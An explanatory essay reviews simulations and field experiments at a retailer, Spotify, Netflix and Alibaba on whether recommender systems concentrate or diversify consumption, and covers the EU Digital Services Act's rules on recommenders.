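Most of the increase in concentration comes from salience (δ), the extra likelihood that customers choose a product because it was recommended. When Fleder and Hosanagar set δ to zero, so that recommendations only made customers aware of products, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by only 1.4% and the discounting filter lowered it by 1.4%. Both filters concentrate sales more as δ rises.

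The answer depends on how much recommendations persuade people beyond informing them, which the simulation can't measure. Fleder and Hosanagar think recommendations rarely just inform people, and cite experiments by Senecal and Nantel in which recommendations influenced people who already knew about every product on offer. But they assumed their main value of δ, and they call for empirical work to measure how much recommendations inform and how much they persuade.

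Whether customers are better off also depends on δ. When δ is zero, the shop sells more and customers find products closer to their tastes, and both gains are larger with the discounting filter. When δ is high, the shop sells even more, but customers' purchases move further from their tastes because they accept a prominent recommendation when a slightly better match is available elsewhere, such as a song a few pages deeper in a music service.

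This makes customers worse off if salience is only a momentary nudge. If it partly represents time saved, as when a display at the front of a shop spares someone a walk down the aisle, Fleder and Hosanagar count it as a benefit, and customers are better off. Distance on the map also leaves out the social value of shared hits.

### Customers who want a change

In the main simulation, people are happy to buy the same product repeatedly. Real customers often want a change, so Fleder and Hosanagar added a penalty for products that a customer has bought often or recently.

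The standard filter increased concentration at every penalty strength tested, though less when the penalty was large. The discounting filter was more sensitive to the penalty, raising the Gini slightly when it was mild and lowering it by 0.03 to 0.04 when it was strong. The effect reverses roughly where the penalty on an item a customer buys half the time equals the boost from a recommendation. Above that point, customers reject suggestions of things they have had too much of and accept less obvious ones. The standard filter rarely suggests less obvious items, so customers have few to accept.

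Fleder and Hosanagar conclude that a filter that discounts popular items should increase variety if people use it only when they want something new. If people see recommendations all the time, as on a personalised radio station or news site, the filter mostly influences ordinary choices and concentration should rise. The second case looks closer to how people use recommenders now.

However, the case that the discounting filter raises concentration is weaker for films and books than for music, because few people buy the same novel twice. When Fleder and Hosanagar ruled out repeat purchases, the standard filter still concentrated sales, because customers' new purchases were products others had already bought, but the discounting filter could reduce concentration. The paper's most quoted result therefore fits a streaming service where people replay favourites better than it fits a bookshop.

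### How far the argument reaches

The simulated market is tiny, and it is not obvious in which direction a larger one would change the result. With only 50 customers, any group of similar customers is a sizeable part of the market, so the group's favourite is likely to be a best-seller overall. Among 50 million customers, a group could have a favourite that hardly anyone else has heard of, and a filter might spread sales over thousands of such favourites. But large catalogues also contain many more products with no sales, which a pure collaborative filter can't recommend.

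The published checks don't settle this because they cover at most 50 customers and 50 products. Within that range, the findings hold up well. Fleder and Hosanagar varied the numbers of customers and products and placed them differently on the map, including a version with a dense cluster and a few remote outliers. The standard filter raised the Gini in all 16 settings, by 0.03 to 0.09. The discounting filter's effect ranged from almost zero to 0.07. Concentration also rose when customers initially knew only the central products, even though a recommender then has the largest number of niche products left to reveal.

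The shop also recommends one product at a time, whereas a real home page shows dozens. More slots could give niche products a place, or they could raise the chance that a customer likes one of several popular products. Best-seller lists of five products produced a higher Gini than lists of one, so the second effect dominates for those lists. The paper does not test longer personalised lists.

This also weakens its claim that a recommender can raise diversity by replacing a best-seller list. The claim rests on the standard filter's 0.81 being lower than the list's 0.85, but the list shows five products and the filter shows one. A list showing only one best-seller also gives 0.81, so the standard filter is no better when both show one product. Only the discounting filter, at 0.74, is clearly better in that comparison.

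The algorithms are simple even for 2009 and use only purchase counts. Fleder and Hosanagar say they would not expect the same dynamics from content-based systems, in which past sales don't determine recommendations. Many modern recommenders fall between these two types.

Finally, the catalogue in Fleder and Hosanagar's model never changes. They suggest that recommenders may only partly offset the variety that online shops gained from larger catalogues. If so, someone who moved from a local record shop to a streaming service would be right to find music more varied, even if the service's recommender was concentrating plays on popular songs. The model instead compares a shop with the same shop without its recommender, a version customers never see.

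Over a longer period, recommendations could also affect the catalogue. Castellini, Fletcher and colleagues (2023), in *Supplier competition on subscription-based platforms in the presence of recommender systems*, model a platform whose recommender has built-in biases. They find that these biases concentrate the market and make it harder for new suppliers to enter, even if the platform does not favour its own products and users are rational. The effect is weaker when users have limited attention, but the platform can restore it by displaying popular items more prominently.

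### Customers who search, and sellers who set prices

In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, customers never search for products, so they learn about unfamiliar ones from the recommender or not at all. People without a recommender would normally search, which makes search a natural baseline. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) compares a model of a personalised recommender with an "organic" model in which users look for items on their own, and finds that the outcomes differ dramatically.

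Economists have also used other baselines. Lee and Wright compare recommendations with purely random choices, and Castellini and colleagues compare them with a world where consumers have complete information, according to a review by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence recommendations*. Almost any useful recommender will seem to concentrate the market when compared with random choice, because random choice spreads purchases widely.

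Calvano and colleagues include search in their model, using the example of people who need a travel guide to California. Without a recommender, people inspect guides in random order, at a small cost each time, and stop when they find one good enough that looking further isn't worthwhile. With a recommender, each person is first shown one guide and either buys it or starts searching. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, and its data resemble those of a real service, with about 30 users per item and ratings for only about 1.2% of possible user-item pairs. The researchers gave it the correct form of users' preferences, so its mistakes come from too little data, not from a wrong model of their tastes.

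*Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) reports that sales became much more concentrated. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, doubled when products differed only in whom they suited, and rose by about 150% when they differed in quality. Halving the number of equally large products would also double the HHI. Products close to the average taste became superstars, while peripheral products lost 16% to 38% of their market share. Users were still better off, by 1.2% when only taste mattered and by 5.8% when products differed in quality, because they found better matches and spent less on searching.

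Part of this concentration is probably desirable. People who inspect products in random order often settle for a decent one, so mediocre products get sales they would lose if everyone knew the alternatives. When quality differs, even a perfect recommender would concentrate sales. The extra concentration compared with random search therefore reflects both the algorithm's bias towards central products and people learning which products are good.

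The feedback loop also appears to matter less in this result than in the two-product model, where concentration depends on past sales determining the next recommendation. Calvano and colleagues trained their system once on ratings of randomly chosen products and once on ratings of products it had itself recommended. Concentration was somewhat higher in the second case, but most of the increase was already present in the first. They conclude that the larger problem lies in the algorithm's estimates. If they are right, collecting unbiased data would help less than Fleder and Hosanagar's account suggests. However, they ran the loop only until the table of ratings was as full as in the random case, which is a short history compared with years of retraining.

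Calzolari and colleagues then let sellers choose their prices, and the average price rose by 7% to 15%, with the largest increases when products differed mainly in taste. One reason is that a recommender sends sellers the customers who like their product most, and those customers will pay more. People who get a good suggestion also have less reason to search, so a seller attracts fewer customers by lowering its price. The higher prices cancel most of what consumers gain from better matches, and can leave them worse off when products differ only in taste. The size of the increase depends on the assumption that the system ignores prices when it chooses what to recommend. A real shop that stopped recommending expensive products would discourage sellers from raising prices.

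More data does not necessarily help consumers. As the system learns more about them, matches improve and prices rise, and past a certain point the higher prices outweigh the better matches. Calvano (2026) summarises their own work in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* and still expects recommenders to benefit consumers overall for reasonable values of the model's parameters.

Other models differ on which markets are most at risk from higher prices. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) presents a model in which customers are unsure how well a product will work and recommendations show them substitutes. The added competition lowers prices in established mass markets, but in young niche markets recommendations raise prices and make consumers worse off, even if the recommender has no systematic bias. This is a problem for the long-tail argument,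 since customers most need help finding things in niche markets.

Requiring recommenders to recommend the same products to everyone would stop them from matching each seller with its keenest customers. When Calvano and colleagues tested this rule in a related paper, prices fell, but people ended up with products that suited them so much less that consumers were worse off overall. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a milder approach, requiring very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling while letting users keep the personalised version.

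## What happened when shops and music services tested recommenders?

Simulations can show how a recommender might concentrate sales, but they have to assume how strongly customers respond to recommendations. Early studies of real customers used sales records, and their results disagreed. Randomised experiments came later, and two of the largest also reached opposite results, probably because each compared its recommender with a different alternative.

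### Early studies of sales records

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) lists the main early studies. Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan (2012) collected data from Amazon's website and concluded that recommendations shifted demand towards niche products. Zhou and co-authors (2010) concluded that recommendations made overall viewing on YouTube more diverse. But Celma and Cano (2008), who used data from the music service Last.fm, linked collaborative filtering to popularity bias.

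Hosanagar, Fleder, Lee and Buja (2014) found that content-based recommendations spread sales more evenly across products but also made different people's consumption overlap more. Both effects can occur together, as in the swapping case in the shop with four customers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of recommender, and Lee and Hosanagar regard the dispute as mainly about collaborative filters.

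The other problem is that sales records rarely include a similar group of customers who saw no recommendations. If Amazon links two books about polar exploration and both start to sell better, the link may be the cause, or a television series may have revived interest in the subject. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell which.

### A retailer's experiment in 2013

Lee and Hosanagar's own study, published in *Information Systems Research* in 2019, has such a group. It uses data on 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products from an experiment that one of North America's five largest retailers ran on its Canadian website from 8 to 22 August 2013.

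The retailer's testing software randomly assigned visitors to three groups:

- 876,301 people saw product pages without recommendations.
- 124,770 people also saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed".
- 137,167 people saw a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased".

Both panels used a standard collaborative filter. It calculated how similar two products were from how often the same people had viewed or bought both, and recommended the products most similar to the one on the page. Newcomers to a page all saw the same suggestions, but returning customers could see different ones because the filter also used their own history. The panel usually showed six products. The software started with 60 days of data and recalculated the similarities every three days.

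Lee and Hosanagar considered a panel of best-sellers or random products as an alternative, but rejected it because it would mostly be irrelevant to someone looking at a particular product. They knew of no retailer that used such a panel.

Recommendations from the "viewed" filter raised the average number of items viewed by 11%, and those from the "purchased" filter raised the number of items per buyer by 5%, from 2.44 to 2.56.

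Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, mostly across the shop's 963 subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers, instead of across individual products. Across the whole shop, both filters made views and purchases more concentrated than they were without recommendations, and the "purchased" filter had the larger effect. The table shows some results by department, and its averages give each department equal weight.

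| Gini coefficient | No recommendations | "Viewed" filter | "Purchased" filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views, average of 16 departments | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Purchases, average of 16 departments | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Purchases, home and pets | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Purchases, sports and recreation | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Purchases, electronics | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

With the "purchased" filter, purchases became more concentrated in 15 of the 16 departments, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. With the "viewed" filter, they became more concentrated in 12, and the increase was significant in four. Concentration did not fall significantly in any department with either filter. When Lee and Hosanagar repeated the analysis for individual products, the increases were larger and significant everywhere.

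The size of these increases is less certain than their direction, because a Gini coefficient tends to be higher when there are fewer sales. Three purchases can cover at most three subcategories, however varied people's tastes are. In the automotive department, where few people bought anything, the Gini was 0.79 without recommendations and 0.91 with the "viewed" filter. The department's figures imply that it had 34 subcategories, and equal sales in just three of them would give a Gini of 0.91. The control group had over six times as many buyers as either of the other groups, so its purchases could cover more subcategories for that reason alone.

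For the comparison across the whole shop, Lee and Hosanagar drew control samples the same size as the smaller groups. They also got similar results when they repeated their analysis with groups of equal size. So the evidence that the filters concentrated sales is fairly good, but the averages in the table probably overstate the effect.

It is also unclear why the "purchased" filter had a stronger effect. Lee and Hosanagar suggest that it may find better matches, or that customers may trust a message about purchases more than one about views. They can't tell which, because their data don't show which products each visitor saw in the panel. Sparse data could be another reason for the stronger effect, since visitors viewed dozens of products for each one they bought, and a filter that relies on purchases therefore has evidence about far fewer products. The gap between the two filters is also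 uncertain. When Lee and Hosanagar compared them directly within each department, the difference in purchases was significant only for office supplies.

### Did niche products gain anything?

Niche products can sell more even when the Gini rises, if recommendations increase sales of every product but popular ones gain most. Lee and Hosanagar report this pattern. They ranked subcategories from least to most popular and added up purchases per user along the ranking. The running total was higher with either filter than without recommendations, including for the least popular quarter and half of subcategories.

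Niche products also lost share. With the "purchased" filter, the share of sales rose from 2.2% to 5.6% for the most popular subcategory, from 10.0% to 14.5% for the top five, and from 81.5% to 84.0% for the most popular quarter of subcategories.

But these shares are hard to reconcile with the claim that niche products sold more. The less popular three quarters of subcategories had 18.5% of sales without recommendations and 16.0% with the filter, while total purchases rose by only about 5%. On these numbers, for every 100 purchases without recommendations there were about 105 with the filter, and purchases from the less popular subcategories fell from 18.5 to 16.8, or by about 9%.

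The two sets of figures may come from different samples or count purchases differently, but a 5% rise in sales is too small to increase every group's sales and also shift this much share. The loss of share is therefore the safer finding. Whether sales also fell matters to producers, because extra sales can lower their unit costs even if their share falls. Niche producers would not get this benefit if their sales fell too.

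### Exploring the same places

Lee and Hosanagar also investigated how people could explore more while sales became more concentrated. They built a network that linked two subcategories whenever the same customer had bought from both. The most popular subcategory had links to 43 others with no recommendations and 61 with the "purchased" filter. The average for the five most popular rose from 36 to 52.

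Customers with the filter therefore bought more kinds of products each, but their extra purchases tended to be in the same popular subcategories. Comedy was the best-selling film genre with the "purchased" filter, and its share of sales was 11 percentage points higher than that of action, the best-selling genre without recommendations. Only 993 people in the experiment bought a film, though, so a fairly small number of purchases could have decided which genre sold best.

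This resembles Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, in which customers' new purchases were often products that other customers had already found. But the experiment provides little evidence about the simulation's other result, that each customer bought a wider variety of products.

During the two weeks, 16,774 visitors, or 1.5%, bought anything. They bought 2.46 items each on average, and most bought only one. A change in the variety of someone's purchases is hard to detect from a single purchase.

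Lee and Hosanagar's measure made changes in individual diversity harder to detect. They calculated a separate Gini for each person over all the subcategories in the shop. Someone who bought from only one of the 963 subcategories would score about 0.9990, and someone who bought equally from two would score 0.9979. The averages for the three groups were all about 0.9984 and differed by less than 0.0001. Individual diversity rose in some departments and fell in others, and most of the changes were not significant. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the filters did not consistently affect individual diversity, but their data are also consistent with a modest effect in either direction. They would have preferred a longer experiment, but the retailer could not run one.

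The experiment also provides little evidence about the feedback loop. The filters learned from visitors across the whole website, and about three quarters of the visitors in the test saw no recommendations. If the retailer had shown the panels to everybody, the recommendations would have influenced much more of the filters' training data.

The filters were also simple compared with today's systems. The method dates from 2001, and the retailer used free software with mostly standard settings. This made the results widely relevant at the time. The firm that ran the test said only two of its several hundred clients with recommenders used content-based ones.

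### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify ran an experiment to get people to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, the app's home page showed all of them a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try".

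Half of Spotify's test groups saw personalised podcast suggestions from a neural network, which used each person's music history and demographic details to predict which podcasts they would follow. The other half saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify chose both lists before the experiment and did not update them. The row of suggestions disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast.

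Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. This increase came entirely from more people trying podcasts. About 6.5% of users streamed at least one podcast with the personalised list, compared with about 4.8% with the popular one. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened with either list streamed slightly less with the personalised one.

Among people who streamed something, the diversity of each person's streams was 11.5% lower on average with personalised suggestions. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity as the Shannon entropy of a person's streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. The formula is −Σ s ln(s), where s is the share of streams in each category. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. The average was 0.55 with personalised suggestions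 and 0.62 without them.

One reason to be careful with this result is that it compares different sets of people. Personalisation persuaded more people to listen, and these extra listeners may have had narrower interests or tried only one podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened anyway and found a similar fall in diversity of 11.3%, but they had to guess who those people were from their age, gender and how long they had had an account. Averaged over everyone in the experiment, diversity was 21% higher with personalisation, because people who listened to nothing score 0 and there were fewer of them.

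Categories are also a crude measure of diversity when people listen to so little. Listeners who saw the popular list streamed about 1.6 times each during the experiment. Holtz and colleagues divide each stream equally among the podcast's category tags, so a listener who streams only one episode of "World's Best Parents", which has four tags, gets a diversity score of 1.39. Someone who streams two different podcasts with one tag each gets at most 0.69. If personalised suggestions had fewer tags, diversity would seem to fall even if people listened to just as many podcasts. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

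Personalisation made listeners less alike in the podcast categories they streamed. Holtz and colleagues found that the typical difference between a listener's mix of categories and the average mix was 6% greater with personalised suggestions. They call this aggregate diversity, but it measures similarity between users, not how evenly streams were spread over podcasts.

The Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts was 0.69 with the popular list and 0.64 with personalised suggestions. The difference was larger for the podcasts people chose to follow, where the Gini among the top 200 was 0.59 with the popular list and 0.45 with the personalised one. Personalisation therefore spread listening more evenly, whereas the retailer's filters concentrated purchases.

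The personalised row also seems to have affected what people did elsewhere in the app. Streams that began outside the home page rose by 10%, and individual diversity among these streams was 3% lower. After the experiment, Spotify gave everyone the personalised row in a lower position, so both groups again saw the same kind of page. The differences between the groups then shrank quickly, so two weeks of different suggestions apparently had little lasting effect on what people looked for.

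### Why the results differ

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retail experiment to differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure may explain some of the difference in individual diversity. It can't explain the difference in concentration, because both studies measured that with the Gini coefficient, which rose at the retailer and fell at Spotify.

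The control groups are a more convincing explanation. At the retailer, people without recommendations found products through search, category pages or links from elsewhere, and they were looking for different things. The panels drew other shoppers towards products that similar customers had already chosen.

In Spotify's test, the control group saw lists of popular podcasts. With 17 countries and six age groups, there were only a few hundred lists for 447,536 people, so on average more than a thousand people saw the same ten podcasts. Personalised suggestions were therefore unlikely to concentrate listening more. The popularity lists probably also explain why individual diversity was higher in the control group, since a country's ten most popular podcasts usually cover several subjects, while suggestions based on one person's taste are more likely to resemble each other.

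Sales were also more concentrated than without recommendations but less concentrated than with a best-seller list, both in the shop with four customers and with the discounting filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

| | Retailer, 2013 | Spotify, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to personalisation | No recommendations | Most popular podcasts for the user's age, gender and country |
| Amount consumed | About 5% more purchases per visitor | 29% more streams per user |
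| Individual diversity | No clear change | About 12% lower among listeners |
| Gini coefficient | Higher | Lower, 0.64 instead of 0.69 |

The algorithms may matter too. The retailer's filters learned from what people had viewed or bought in the shop. Spotify's model had no podcast history for these users and relied on their taste in music, which may have led it to recommend more obscure podcasts.

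An experiment with all three alternatives on the same service could separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the choice of control group. Spotify could have come close, because it kept some users who never saw the "Podcasts to Try" row, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of their analysis. Including them might have shown whether personalised suggestions concentrate listening compared with no suggestions, as the retailer's did.

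Holtz and colleagues warn that personalisation could increase listening in the short run but hurt a service later. They cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that people who listened more widely were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. But people who enjoy music more may both listen more widely and stay longer, so making someone's listening more varied wouldn't necessarily keep them on the service. The podcast experiment didn't measure whether people stayed, so it can't show whether personalisation had this later effect.

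Both experiments lasted only two weeks, and Spotify's lists did not change during that time. A recommender that keeps learning can go on changing people's feeds after a test ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a 2022 experiment in which a large Chinese short-video app promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 15%, and for the next eight weeks gaming videos' share of the feed was about 4% larger than in the control group. Luo and colleagues did not calculate a measure of variety, but the HHI of the 38 content category shares they report is about 0.04 in both groups, so the mix changed without becoming noticeably more concentrated. Concentration on particular videos or creators within a category could still have changed.

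## What happens when personalisation is improved or switched off?

The retailer and Spotify tested whether to personalise at all, but many large services already personalise most of what they show. Their engineers keep making the recommender more accurate, and European law now requires the largest platforms to let users switch profiling off. An experiment at Netflix measured how improving a recommender's accuracy affects variety. Another, at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, measured what happens when a recommender loses its data about users.

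### Two months of updates at Netflix

The Netflix experiment compared a frozen recommender with one that kept receiving updates. It ran from February to April 2025 and included 8,559,252 subscribers. Aridor and colleagues describe the updates as routine. Engineers changed the structure of the ranking model, adjusted how much weight its training gives to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, added separate rankers for particular interfaces, and refreshed the data that feeds the models. None of the updates targeted titles by popularity, so any change in concentration was a side effect.

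| Outcome | Change with the updates |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Superstars, the top 5% of titles by plays, lost share in both recommendations and plays. Most of that share went to the middle tail, while the share held by the bottom half of the catalogue barely changed. This contradicts a common prediction that personalisation would help hits and niche titles at the expense of everything in between.

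The shift is small. An HHI 1.2% lower is equivalent to a market having about 101 equally popular titles instead of 100. Plays also changed much less than recommendations did, probably because people search for titles, continue series they have already started, and ignore much of what the home page shows them.

Here, the average subscriber played more distinct titles, and total plays were less concentrated. Individual and aggregate diversity therefore rose together, unlike with the discounting filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

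It is less clear whether people liked what they watched any better. Subscribers with the updates gave 0.57% more positive ratings. They also finished, or watched at least 45 minutes of, 1.3% more titles on the first day of viewing. But the share of rated titles that got a thumbs up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least half an hour. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the updates led people to start extra titles, and that people tend to like their later picks less than their first ones. When they tried to account for this effect, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse. The safest reading is that people found more titles they liked, and that the average title was about as good as before.

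The rise in viewing is also less surprising than the fall in concentration. Netflix had tested each update separately to check that it was an improvement, so the updates together should raise engagement. There was no similar reason to expect them to reduce concentration.

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommender spreads attention. The catalogue is also unusual because Netflix licenses or commissions every title in it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts the American catalogue at about 7,000 titles, so the bottom half would be about 3,500 professionally made films and series. On a service where anyone can upload, the bottom half includes a huge number of items with almost no audience, and a similar improvement might help them even less.

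The study also lasted only sixty days, although the gains in engagement held steady or grew from week to week. Both groups had a personalised recommender throughout.

### Why better inference helps the middle

Aridor and colleagues explain their results with a model of one viewer and three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. Each title's value to the viewer has two parts. The first, μ, is its general appeal, which is the same for everyone and highest for the superstar. The second, θ, is how much better or worse the title suits this viewer.

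The recommender knows μ but has only a noisy estimate of θ, called η. In the more detailed version of the model, it gives each title the score

s = μ + w × η

and recommends the title with the highest score. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how reliable the estimate is. If tastes have a variance of 1, then w = δλ / (1 + δλ), where λ stands for the amount of data about the title and δ for the quality of the technology. With little data or poor technology, w is close to 0 and the score is little more than the title's general appeal. The system then recommends the superstar to almost everyone.

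Suppose the superstar, the middle-tail title and the long-tail title have a general appeal of 1, 0 and −1, and λ values of 9, 1 and 0.1, respectively. A viewer feels the same about the superstar as most people do, so it is worth 1 to them. They like the middle-tail title much more than most people do, with a θ of 1.8, so it is worth 1.8 to them. Suppose also that the recommender's estimates are exactly right. When δ is 1, the middle-tail title's weight is 0.50 and its score is 0.9, so the system recommends the superstar. When δ doubles, the weight rises to 0.67 and the score to 1.2, so the system recommends the title the viewer prefers.

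A second viewer also has an average opinion of the superstar but loves the long-tail title, with a θ of 3, so it is worth 2 to them. Doubling δ raises the long-tail title's score only from −0.73 to −0.50, still far below the superstar's. In this example, δ would have to be more than 20 times its starting value before the system recommended the long-tail title. Fewer viewers have a long-tail title as their favourite, so even successful matches would add little to total plays.

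The model also explains why viewing rises. A recommendation makes a title somewhat more attractive, and the viewer then picks the best option or watches nothing. Some people who would not have watched a recommended superstar title will watch a recommended middle-tail one, so more people watch something and more of what they watch comes from recommendations. This matches the data, in which the share of sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%.

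This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain their combined findings. They assume that, at Netflix's level of technology, improvements produce more new matches for the middle tail than for the long tail. The detailed version of the model shows that this holds only for a range of δ. When the technology is very accurate, viewers already get the middle-tail titles they want, so further gains go to the long tail. The experiment can't test this, but if it is right, better recommenders could still benefit the long tail, though much later than Anderson hoped.

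The model could also explain why Netflix's results differ from the retailer's. In the model, a crude recommender that shows everyone the superstar concentrates choices more than having no recommender, because each recommendation makes the superstar more attractive. Improving that recommender then reverses some of the concentration. The retailer's simple filter might have been close to the crude recommender, and Netflix's system much better. The model does not show whether a good recommender would leave choices more or less concentrated than having none.

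### Going back to older methods

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate what Netflix would lose if it went back to simpler recommenders. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to five weeks of data from about 2 million American subscribers in early 2025, then used it to predict the effect without switching anyone to those recommenders.

The model infers each person's current tastes from what they have watched, then adds a bonus for any title that appears in the large banner at the top of the home page, among the 25 most prominent recommendations, or among the top 100. Netflix recommends titles to people who are already likely to watch them, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of a recommendation. However, Netflix also adds random variation to its recommendations in order to learn, so people with similar histories see somewhat different pages. The researchers use the differences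 in what these people watch to estimate the effect of a recommendation.

To simulate an alternative, they replaced every subscriber's recommendations with those of another system and calculated what people would choose. Engagement in the table is the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
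| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Netflix described using matrix factorisation in 2015. The researchers used a plain, untuned version, so the table probably makes Netflix's actual system look worse than it was.

In the popularity row, viewing becomes far more concentrated when measured by the HHI, but the Gini coefficient barely changes. The HHI mostly reflects the largest shares, which grow when everyone sees the same hits. The Gini compares the audiences of all 7,000 titles. Most of these audiences are tiny under any system, and those of the promoted hits become more equal to each other. A study that reported only the Gini would have found that a best-seller page had almost no effect on variety.

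Replacing Netflix's current recommendations with random ones reduces the HHI by only 2.5%. Of the three alternatives, random titles are the closest to having no useful recommender, so the current system seems to add little concentration to what people would choose anyway. That is quite different from the retailer's result in 2013. But random recommendations promote obscure titles, so viewing might be more concentrated with no recommendations at all than with random ones.

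People are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them than an average subscriber is without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute about 51% of this difference to Netflix picking people who were already more likely to watch the title, and another 7% to the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42% arises because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would. This last part is largest for moderately popular titles, which fits the experiment. Hits appeal to nearly everyone, so targeting adds less, and the smallest titles may be too niche to target well.

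The researchers checked the model against a separate randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of the others. The model's predictions of where viewing would move had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the model works for changes of that size, but a home page with nothing except hits is a much larger change. Zielnicki and colleagues point out that people might stop trusting such a page, which would make the losses larger than the model predicts. Users might also search more, which would make the losses smaller.

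The results of the two Netflix studies are fairly consistent. The experiment's two months of updates raised the number of days with a play by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the 4% difference between the current system and matrix factorisation. The updates also closed roughly the same fraction of the gap in concentration. However, the studies have five authors in common and examine the same service, so neither is an independent check on the other.

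### What European law requires

Article 27, one of the two main rules on recommenders in the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), covers all online platforms except those run by the smallest firms. Platforms must explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in deciding what people see and why some count for more than others. If users can choose between several versions of a recommender, the platform must let them switch at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

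Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that does not rely on profiling. Profiling roughly means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will like. The wording in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* includes very large search engines as well. Netflix falls outside these rules because it supplies its own catalogue and does not host what users upload.

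Article 38 leaves the design of the alternative to the platform and does not mention variety. A company could offer the newest posts, the most popular ones, a selection by editors or items similar to the one on screen, and each would affect variety differently.

The law also does not say how many people must use the option, and design can make it hard to find. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines on the Act (EDPB, 2025) that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling. In April 2025, the German civil rights group GFF (2025) complained that Meta makes its alternative feed counter-intuitive to choose and prevents users from setting it as the default. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar complaint about YouTube. These are allegations, not rulings, but if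 they are correct, few people will have used the alternatives. Those who did will be unusually determined, so their behaviour would be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone switched.

### Alibaba without personal data

Experiments that switch personalisation off for randomly chosen people avoid this problem. The largest study of the effect on concentration is *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), for which Tianshu Sun and co-authors worked with Alibaba to simulate a strict data protection rule. For half of the 555,800 customers in the sample, the home page recommender used demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases as usual, according to a summary from USC Marshall (2023), the business school where Sun worked at the time. For the other half, the recommender could use only data about products and merchants.

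Without personal data, recommendations became much more concentrated on a few products. CKGSB (2024), the business school Sun later joined, reports that the number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and that the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the places. Clicks as a share of products shown fell by 75.3%, and the value of sales fell by 81.1%.

Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales value, and leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's summary describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which does not fit the 79% loss. If the two groups cover all sellers, the percentages imply that small and medium-sized sellers' share of sales fell from roughly a fifth to roughly a tenth.

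This is partly because a recommender that picks the product most likely to sell, but has no information about the customer, will tend to show everyone the same products. In Aridor and colleagues' model, such a system puts zero weight on individual taste.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the same experiment in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* and found that people without personalised recommendations searched more and bought more through search. The 81% fall therefore seems to refer to sales through the home page, and customers' total spending must have fallen by less.

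The generic home page also changed the mix of products. It showed 300% more groceries and furniture, and people then searched for 20% more products in those categories. In categories such as clothing, where people saw 90% fewer products, they searched for 9% more, often with longer and more specific queries. The extra searching made up for only a small part of the products missing from the home page, but specific searches may lead people to less popular products. The published figures cover the concentration of recommendations but not of purchases overall, which probably changed less.

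The experiment is probably close to a worst case. Alibaba took personal data away from a system that depended on them, without having spent years developing an alternative. Everybody in the treatment group also lost personalisation, whereas Article 38 lets people choose. Those who switch it off may be people for whom it worked badly, and they would lose less than the average customer in the experiment.

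Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement at Netflix by a modelled 12%, a much smaller loss than Alibaba's loss of clicks. The two figures measure different things, since Netflix's includes titles that people search for themselves. The type of product probably matters too, because a hit series suits millions of people, while the best-selling coat is the wrong size, price or style for most shoppers.

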